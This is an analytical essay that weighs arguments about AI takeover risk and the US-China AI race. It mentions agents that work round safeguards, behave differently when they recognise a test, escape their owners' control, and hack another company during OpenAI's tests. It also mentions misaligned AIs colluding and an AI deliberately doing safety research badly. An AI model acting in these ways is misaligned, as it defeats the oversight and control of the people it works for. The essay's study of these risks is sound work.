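Good's argument concerns what a machine could do, while the comparison with a new species concerns what goals it might have. Humans control the world more than any other animal does, largely because of their intelligence, and gorillas survive only where humans let them. If people build something more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the gorillas' position. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as saying that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," though he calls the logic far from airtight.

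Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to make it tighter. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, breaks the argument into four premises:

- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
- Their goals will by default conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
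- Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third. He is least sure that AIs will have large-scale goals, and he worries that he relied too much on imagining AI as a kind of person. He also notes that humans became dominant through both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and that their intelligence would have achieved nothing without that drive.

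The comparison with humans and chimpanzees is weakest on the drive to survive. Evolution gave humans that drive because ancestors who lacked it left fewer descendants, and humans competed with other animals for land and food. An AI can be intelligent without wanting to survive. AI developers also design and train their systems, decide which versions to keep, and can test them before release, while chimpanzees had no such influence over humans.

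Garfinkel also doubts the classic disaster stories, in which somebody gives a finished superintelligence a crude goal such as making paperclips. In machine learning, developers usually give feedback from the start, so a system's behaviour develops alongside its abilities. This training can also teach behaviour that nobody could spell out in rules, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter. Garfinkel asks why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

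These objections weaken the second-species argument without defeating it. A system could learn to recognise human preferences as reliably as it recognises faces, and still not act on them. Training is also a form of selection. Ngo argues that AI gets its goals from training rather than from competition with other species, because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that the goals a system learns there may later grow in scope. Companies have a commercial reason to encourage goal-directed behaviour, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks without help. An AI that did not evolve could therefore still end up with dangerous goals, depending on how developers train it.

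AI Impacts lists other objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. Human power may also have come more from shared culture than from individual brains. This last point is less reassuring than it seems, since AI systems can share what they learn by copying it. The calculator is a better objection, because it shows that the argument depends on the kind of ability an AI has. Yudkowsky accepted this in a 2021 exchange with Ngo, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He was quite ready to believe that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, before any catastrophe. He was more alarmed by AI that could design molecular machines.

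Ngo thinks the argument deserves attention even from people who doubt it. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people should prepare, even if they were unsure whether the message was genuine or the aliens were hostile.

### Why electricity offers no parallel

Electricity starts fires and kills people, and engineers had to learn to make it safe. But it doesn't pursue aims, so it won't look for a way around a melted fuse, and a safeguard that works today will work against the same current tomorrow. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Fermi's reactor, where the uranium bricks did not try to push the control rod back out.

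An AI agent is useful largely because it looks for ways round obstacles. If a programmer asks one to repair some software and the first method fails, it tries another. The same skill may lead it past a safeguard, and a more capable agent will find more ways past it. An agent is also harder to test than a fuse, which behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a house. If the agent can recognise a test, it may behave differently during it.

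All of this requires only that the agent choose its actions by their likely results and have a goal that the safeguard obstructs. It does not have to be malicious or conscious. Without such a goal, AI would be much more like electricity. A program that translates one sentence at a time, for example, has no goal that would lead it to resist its owner.

### The AI Futures Project against Narayanan and Kapoor

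*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the fullest reply to the ordinary-technology view. It was published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and answers Narayanan and Kapoor's essay point by point. The group expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems will show that most judgements about what AI cannot do are mistaken.

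Scott Alexander, a member of the team, had doubted that there would be a fast takeoff when he wrote about technological races in 2023. His views had clearly moved towards faster progress since then, but they had not necessarily reversed, because a loop that begins within ten years could still take years, rather than days or months, to produce vastly superhuman AI.

The two sides agree more about self-improvement than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and that its role would probably grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project also expects no sudden break, but thinks the curve will be very steep. It compares the curve to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

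Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that faster progress in laboratories need not mean faster change outside them. The AI Futures Project answers that the laboratories are also users of AI, and that they face little regulation, know the technology well and can adopt a new model at once. The 2026 hacking incident, which began in a company's own tests, supports this answer. But AI agents did badly in Kapoor and colleagues' test of open-ended research, and if AI cannot do that part of the work, people will continue to limit the speed of the loop. However, many results in AI research are easy to check, such as whether a new training method saves computing power, so AI could speed up a large part of the work before it can do the rest well.

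The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the delay reflects how much data current AI needs, not a law of nature. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may already have most of the skill, because evolution gave them balance and coordination. That makes teenagers a poor measure of how little data a machine could need, but it does not show that machines can't learn from less data than they use now.

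The dispute about superintelligence is partly about words. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not well defined across species and cannot be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine could be larger than a human. They ask whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size. Despite such puzzles, anyone can say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Likewise, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though it may be meaningless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

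The parody shows that superintelligence is a coherent idea, but it does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, that power matters more than intelligence and that people can limit the power they give to AI. They could accept that an AI might be as far beyond humans as Mozart was beyond a tree shrew, and still ask what it could do without access to money, machines or computer networks. The AI Futures Project answers that a sufficiently intelligent system could gain such access itself, for instance by influencing officials.

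Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that humans are already close to the limit of what is possible at some important tasks, such as forecasting elections, because chance decides so much. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Since the 1980s, researchers have identified unusually good forecasters and then found better ways to combine their predictions, and each advance beat what had seemed the best available. The group admits that forecasting may have little room left for improvement. The reader who had taught motorcycling also noted that athletic records keep falling, but by smaller and smaller amounts, which is the opposite of an explosion. The limit probably varies from task to task. That favours the AI Futures Project, since an AI would not have to surpass humans at everything to become dangerous, and a large advantage at hacking, for example, might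 be enough.

Both sides value controls such as monitoring and limited permissions. The AI Futures Project thinks these controls will work while AI is close to human ability, and will buy time to find something better. It doubts that they will hold against a superintelligence, and compares relying on them to relying on a good password against the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still check their staff's loyalty, because no security is good enough to make loyalty unimportant. In the worst ending of the group's scenario, the United States and China each depend on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal.

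## The view that AI is safe and will give the leading country a lasting advantage

Many people in Washington fear that China will build better AI than the United States and use it as it likes. In its pure form, this view is that AI will do what its operators want and that the country that leads in AI will keep its advantage. But people who want the United States to stay ahead give at least four different arguments, and some of these people think AI is very dangerous.

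| Argument for racing | Historical comparison | Assumption about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| *China is the danger:* AI is a harmless tool, and the risk lies in who dominates it | The Cold War | There is no problem to solve |
| *Winning:* the leading country will remain the richest and strongest | Britain's industrial lead, the space race | Research and ordinary law enforcement will be enough |
| *Buying time:* AI is dangerous but manageable, and a lead leaves room for caution | The Manhattan Project and the nuclear order that followed | The problem is unsolved, but people can solve it if they have time |
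| *An edge:* nobody will dominate, but an advantage is still worth having | Wartime radar and codebreaking | Each system has to be reliable enough for its particular use |

Only the arguments about China and about winning belong to the view that AI is safe and decisive. People who want to buy time are closer to the view that AI is a revolution that is hard to align, while someone who wants an edge can accept the view that AI is an ordinary technology. All of them can oppose a unilateral pause, so it is easy to miss that they would want a leading country to use its lead in quite different ways.

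### China as the danger

Marc Andreessen led the team that developed Mosaic, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes as the first easy-to-use graphical web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a nearly 7,000-word essay in which he told people to stop "freaking out" (Guzman, 2023).

Andreessen argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so its effects depend on its owners. He expects the Chinese government to use it to control its own population and to spread that system abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his conclusion that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" while the West does not. He compares the situation to the Cold War and borrows Ronald Reagan's strategy that the West should win and the Soviet Union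 should lose.

According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen therefore wants big companies and startups to build AI as aggressively as they can, and wants open-source AI to spread without barriers. He thinks governments should work with companies on particular risks, but should not let the largest companies use "incorrect claims of AI risk" to win protection from competitors.

Andreessen's argument depends on his claim that there is no alignment problem. According to Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of his essay, his reason is that AI is about as likely as a toaster to become sentient. That is a fair reply to people who fear that AI will become conscious and hate them, but an agent can act against its owner's wishes without having feelings. Andreessen wrote when chatbots could do little without a person typing the next request. Three years later,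 agents that people owned but did not control hacked another company during OpenAI's tests.

### Winning as national policy

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which aims to secure "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the United States had to win the race "to remain the leading economic and military power" (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

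American officials have meant two different things by winning, and the two meanings support opposite policies on chips, the industry's most important export. Sacks has said it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as Transformer reports. The United States does better in this contest for customers by selling more chips, even to China. Officials under President Biden worried more about which country would first reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In that contest, the United States does better by keeping its chips away from China. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

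Sacks's aim would put the United States in a position like Britain's in the nineteenth century, when much of the world bought British machinery. Such a lead lasts only while customers find it costly to switch suppliers. The plan's own comparison, to the space race, is weaker because reaching the Moon first brought the United States prestige but no lasting power over other countries.

Trump's speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026 went further than the plan. Besides saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, he said AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" (Al-Monitor, *Trump at UN*, 2026). He also announced that American government documents would call all AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026), which makes his slogan hard to assess. If the term covers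 every AI product, he was predicting an advantage in an important industry. If it keeps its usual meaning of AI far beyond the best humans, he was predicting something much larger, and the success of American chatbots is not evidence for that prediction.

Trump repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax. He likened them to warnings about climate change, according to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). He also rejected international supervision of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He said American law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary. Those agencies can deal with a company that breaks the law, but arresting its managers would not stop an AI system that had already escaped their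 control.

Trump's administration has been more cautious than his speech. In its action plan, it called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and admitted that their inner workings are poorly understood. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also says its Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged AI companies to bring in outside evaluators, much as he had proposed. These measures suggest that the administration sees some danger in AI, and that the view of AI as safe and decisive describes Trump's public argument better than his policy.

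### A lead that buys time

The essay series *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most detailed case for an American lead in AI. He does not think AI is safe. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls reliably controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and says failure could easily be catastrophic. That danger is part of why he wants America to lead.

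In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. They might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show how much such a lead could matter, he cites the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

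If a century of progress takes ten years, each year brings ten years' worth of new weapons, so a lead of two or three years is as large as the coalition's twenty- or thirty-year lead over Iraq. A lead of two months would be worth only twenty months of ordinary progress, which is seldom decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. But to gain even a twenty-year advantage in two months, a country would need to progress at 120 times the ordinary rate and turn its inventions into weapons almost as quickly.

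Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He admits nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there will be. His conclusion that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" depends on several such inventions working at once, because a rival that kept a few warheads could still destroy cities.

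In 2024 he thought American laboratories were well ahead, but that China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing research. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He also noted that a leading Chinese model, Yi-34B, seemed to use almost the same design as Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released openly. This example is a problem for Andreessen, who wants both Western dominance and open-source AI, because China can copy open-source models too.

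The lead matters for safety because it gives a country time to be careful. If the United States were two years ahead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. If it were only two months ahead, it would have no time to spare and would probably rush. Aschenbrenner has little hope that a treaty could take the place of a lead. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking a treaty.

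These two parts of Aschenbrenner's argument are in tension. The more each month of a lead is worth, the less willing a government will be to give up six months for safety checks. The government would also have to know how far behind its rival was, which would be hard to judge given the spying and secret programmes he expects. His plan works best when the lead is large, visible and not so valuable that the leading country refuses to give up any of it.

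Aschenbrenner bases his plan for the period after the race on a nuclear precedent. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for joining an agreement not to build nuclear weapons. Once an American victory in AI was clear, he would have the United States offer China a similar bargain, with a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option. But he warns that a country about to fall permanently behind has a strong incentive to attack the leader's computing centres before that happens. The dangerous period would therefore come before the offer, when the leader was pulling away and its rival could still act to stop it.

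He models the period before on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In *IV. The Project*, he recalls that officials and many scientists first dismissed the possibility of a bomb, then mobilised when the evidence became too strong. He expects governments to respond to AGI in the same way. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with popularising the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. The comparison is useful for predicting how a government might come to take a new technology seriously, but much less useful for alignment, because the bomb had to explode on command but had no goals of its own.

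*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different objection, that his story of an unavoidable national contest helps cause that contest. This is plausible, since American essays can influence Chinese officials too. But the objection would be stronger if there were good reason to think that China would hold back if the United States did.

### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei made a related proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from authoritarian states. It would then draw in other countries with "robust military superiority (the stick)" and a share of AI's benefits (the carrot), as quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. He compared this with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Amodei hoped the coalition's offer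 would spread democracy, whereas Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's politics.

Three months later, Amodei argued for export controls, saying that a country whose AI helped build better AI might turn "a temporary lead" into a durable one. Murrell (2025), in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, pointed out that this argument depended heavily on the word "might". In the same month, in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, wrote of a chance to establish a "historic advantage".

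In these writings Amodei treated alignment as a serious problem that good companies could manage while moving fast. As late as January 2026, he proposed modest regulation, with transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* found this hard to reconcile with his forecast of very powerful AI within a year or two, because California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a light transparency law. In May, his company, Anthropic, still described the democracies' main task as avoiding "squandering our advantage".

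By September Amodei wanted to slow down. He said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in OpenAI's tests might be able to take over computers across the entire internet.

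In November he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. He still thinks people can build AI safely, and Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei has changed his mind about the speed of AI development but not about China. His September essay asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry responded angrily, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. That reaction exposes the weak point in his plan, which is that he needs China's cooperation for a global slowdown while trying to make sure that China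 cannot catch up.

Critics also question why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that being authoritarian describes how a country treats its own people and does not show that it threatens others. That is true, but Amodei could reply that a government with overwhelming power needs watching whatever its record. Bauschard (2026) raises a stronger objection in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, factories and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

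### An edge without domination

*High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a more modest argument that avoids most of these questions. It says the AI race has no finish line, and that a small advantage brings a proportionate gain in growth and national power, which is still worth having. In an Olympic sprint, by contrast, a tiny difference in speed separates gold from silver.

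Radar and codebreaking in the Second World War are examples of such an edge. Radar helped Britain survive the German air attacks of 1940, and reading German naval messages helped it protect its convoys, but neither allowed Britain to dominate anyone. Germany had good radar as well, and Britain's advantage came largely from the system of telephone lines and control rooms that turned radar sightings into orders for pilots.

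Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig makes the same point about AI in an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), *AI and International Security*. He says a military that cannot absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues argue that broad technologies and long-run economic strength have often mattered more to the balance of power than particular weapons. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers meant it for trade, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

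They also explain why it matters whether the advantage is gradual. A country that is permanently behind in AI loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits grow gradually with investment, but it has a reason to strike early if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. A world where leads bring only modest advantages is therefore safer than the one Aschenbrenner describes, even for the countries that are behind.

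The advantage can be large, however. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Several countries rely on hidden submarines to deter a nuclear attack, so progress in this field could upset the balance of power even without superintelligence.

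The argument for an edge assumes relatively little about alignment. A general needs an AI system that plans supply routes reliably, and does not need to know whether a superintelligence would obey. If AI proves hard to align, its military value falls, because commanders will hesitate to use systems they cannot trust. The argument for an edge is the easiest of the four to defend, but it gives the weakest reason to race. If power grows in proportion to progress, a six-month delay means losing roughly six months of benefits, and a government can weigh that loss against what it might learn about safety in the meantime.

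### Who gains from talk of a race

Many of the people who warn about China would profit if the government acted on their warnings. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. He said in 2023 that his conversations in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, 2023). His partner Anjney Midha said of the race, "We must win" (Semafor, *The US 'must win' the AI race with China*, 2025). Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essays appeared, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

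Transformer has collected many more examples. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose a bill on safety testing because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the government for the action plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data. In 2017 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly asked the government for billions of dollars, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

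Calls to slow down can be profitable too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed slowing the race. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine but doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves. Even Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Nearly everyone who argues about AI has a financial interest in it, so that interest alone isn't enough to refute an argument.

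A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take his word for something. They had to take Altman's word for his statement about a secret Chinese project, so his interest in the money was a good reason to doubt it. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War relies on public facts, so readers can check it without knowing what he has invested in.

Transformer's strongest evidence is China's own approach to AI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into use across industry. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On this evidence, Chinese planners hold something close to the ordinary-technology view, and Americans who think they are in a race to superintelligence may be largely alone in pursuing it.

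That weakens the case for hurrying now, but Aschenbrenner predicted that China would join the race once AI became impressive enough, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies already say they are pursuing AGI. The Manhattan Project began under similar uncertainty. Its scientists feared a German bomb, and although Germany never came close to building one, the American bomb still changed the balance of power.

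## Can one dismiss alignment and still need to win a race?

Some opponents of AI regulation say that AI is just another technology, so nobody needs to worry about alignment. They also say that the United States cannot afford any delay, because it has to beat China. Scott Alexander replies that if AI is just another technology, there is no race worth winning. The argument of his 2023 essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* has four steps:

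1. If AI is like electricity, cars or computers, it matters little which country is first, because the others catch up.
2. Being first matters decisively only if AI crosses some threshold in a fast takeoff.
3. A fast takeoff leaves no time to correct errors, so alignment would then be the main worry.
4. Therefore nobody can both dismiss alignment and insist on winning.

Alexander is arguing against people who hold the safe-and-decisive view, not against every race. He would want people who knew how to align AI to reach dangerous levels of capability before people who did not care about alignment, although he would rather everybody adopted the solution. His argument therefore does not apply to Aschenbrenner, who wants an American lead partly to make time for safety.

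Alexander starts from the historical claim that Edison, Benz and Ford grew rich but the balance of power between countries stayed much the same. Even if that is right, a country that falls behind can take decades to catch up, and if it goes to war in the meantime, it has to fight with fewer trucks.

### Bombs and bombers

Alexander calls nuclear weapons a "binary technology" because a country either has a bomb that can destroy a city or does not. Alexander thinks AI is like the stealth bomber instead. When the United States built one, its rivals still had bombers that were only a little worse and a little easier to detect. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI still has AI that is only slightly worse. The exception would be a level of ability at which AI starts to improve itself without limit. Other countries might never catch up with the first one to reach that level.

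This distinction is useful but less sharp than it looks. Nuclear weapons also came in degrees. Hydrogen bombs were hundreds of times more powerful than the first atomic bombs, and a country with a few bombs and no missiles was still far behind. A technology that improves by degrees can also have sudden effects. If AI made submarines a little easier to find each year, this would change nothing for years, because some submarines could still hide and retaliate. Once none of them could, the country that owned them would have lost its deterrent, even though nobody had made a breakthrough.

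The size of a country's lead over its rivals may matter more than reaching any particular level of ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progress as numbered levels. Level 30 might give a country complete dominance over a rival at level 15, but very little advantage over a rival at level 29. So a country could win decisively without a fast takeoff, as long as it kept widening its lead.

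Alexander's second premise fails if a lead in AI can compound like this, which is an empirical question. Two reasons to doubt that a slowly growing lead would end in domination appear in a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. The losing country would see the result coming and could spy on the leader or attack it. The benefits of gradual progress also tend to spread across borders. But the prospect of an attack is not a reason to think a slow race is safe.

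Alexander concedes that AI might tip the balance of "a badly timed war". This is a large concession because governments do not always choose when their wars happen. A government could believe that AI will never take off and still fear being two years behind in a war over Taiwan. So the premise is wrong if "decisive" means enough to win a war, but much more plausible if it means enough to dominate the world. Still, the fear of a badly timed war is an ordinary military reason to hurry, like the reason for building better aircraft, and does not show that every delay for safety is unacceptable.

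### Time to correct mistakes

Alexander's third premise is that a fast takeoff would be very hard to survive. Developers normally find the faults in one version of a system before they build the next. They couldn't do this in a fast takeoff because the AI would skip, in Alexander's terms, from level N to level N + 1,000,000. He adds that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs expects disaster, though the views of his acquaintances are only weak evidence about AI.

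The premise fails if alignment is easy. An AI that wants what its developers want has a reason to give its successors the same aims, just as a kind person would refuse a pill that made him cruel. If developers aligned the first version, the speed of later progress would matter much less. But they would have to do this before seeing how it behaved with far greater abilities.

The premise also fails if AI can do the alignment work. A takeoff that does years of research in a night might include years of safety research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human abilities and use it to align more powerful systems, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Supporters of racing can also cite Amodei's point that researchers learn little from weak systems, which implies that slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

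Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer first that much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer who will not stop. Second, if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from AI at each level of capability before the next level arrives. This second answer is weaker if AI does the safety research, because that research might then speed up as much as everything else, though a badly aligned AI could deliberately do it badly. Other things being equal, a fast takeoff makes alignment harder, but Alexander needs a stronger claim than that to call the outcome hopeless.

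The safe-and-decisive view is therefore consistent, but its holders cannot defend it by saying that AI is just another technology. They have to say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology in the power it gives, yet easy to control. Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster helps him dismiss alignment, but it makes his fear of Chinese dominance harder to understand, because a country's lead in toasters would not threaten anyone.

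Alexander later made a more practical charge of inconsistency, that some critics who call AI safety rules a gift to China also support selling it chips, which would help it far more. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to that essay, he estimates that the rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training AI, while the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. His argument doesn't depend on any assumption about takeoffs, but it applies only to light regulation. A long pause would set the United States back much more than a 2% rise in training costs would.

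### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on electricity or cars. They grant the two assumptions that a supporter of racing has to make. One is that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that if both are true, a race risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy in the country that wins.

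The risk of war is the one that Aschenbrenner also recognises, that a country about to fall permanently behind may attack first. Katzke and Futerman add that it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
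- The American project stays secret. This is unlikely, given the size of the data centres and the amount of power they use.
- China thinks it might win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

Espionage makes matters worse. If China can steal American research, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would lead to war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over computers that appear harmless. They do not rule out war, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an intelligence explosion that was plainly under way might alarm a rival just as much. Their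 doubts are not much help to supporters of racing, because a Chinese government that thought superintelligence was science fiction would not be trying to build it.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but argue that the risk is higher if superintelligence is decisive. An AI that could overwhelm the world's armies would be a mortal danger to its own makers if it escaped. This is true however slowly they built it, so the point is firmer than Alexander's claim about fast takeoffs. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive AI would have to beat rivals' AI that was nearly as good, which suggests very rapid improvement. This argument has the same weakness as Alexander's, since alignment might be easy or keep pace with the improvement.

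The threat to democracy would remain even if the AI obeyed every order. The few people in charge of it could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one, so a coup would be much more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would need to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should, but that a hurried and secret project would leave no time to work out how. A supporter of racing can reply that Americans would have even less say if China won, so the danger of a coup makes winning less valuable but not worse than losing.

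AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version of the argument, calls Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" a mirage. In that scenario, the United States and its allies would permanently keep the kind of advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

### When does it pay to hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of the AI race turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if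 it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

Those payoffs assume that racing is very dangerous, which the two sides dispute. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at the research organisation RAND, shows when each description is correct. Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, and *x* the chance that a cautious country still beats a racing one. Racing against a cautious rival then brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it also creates a shared danger, with harm *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they can agree to hold back, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

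Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating a racing one. Against a cautious rival, racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The country should therefore race if the danger of racing reduces its expected payoff by less than 16.

A larger prize strengthens the case for racing if the danger stays the same. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, though they acknowledge that the two may not be. Katzke and Futerman's central claim is that AI powerful enough to bring a very large prize is also more dangerous. If they are right, raising the prize, *A*, also raises the danger, *c*, so a bigger prize need not be a better reason to race.

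*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simpler test. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good, the chance has to be 50%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a country whose rival is holding back is in no danger of losing. It does affect how sure the country must be that its rival is holding back. One commenter pointed out that leaders may judge the stakes differently from their countries, since superintelligence might save them personally from ageing and death.

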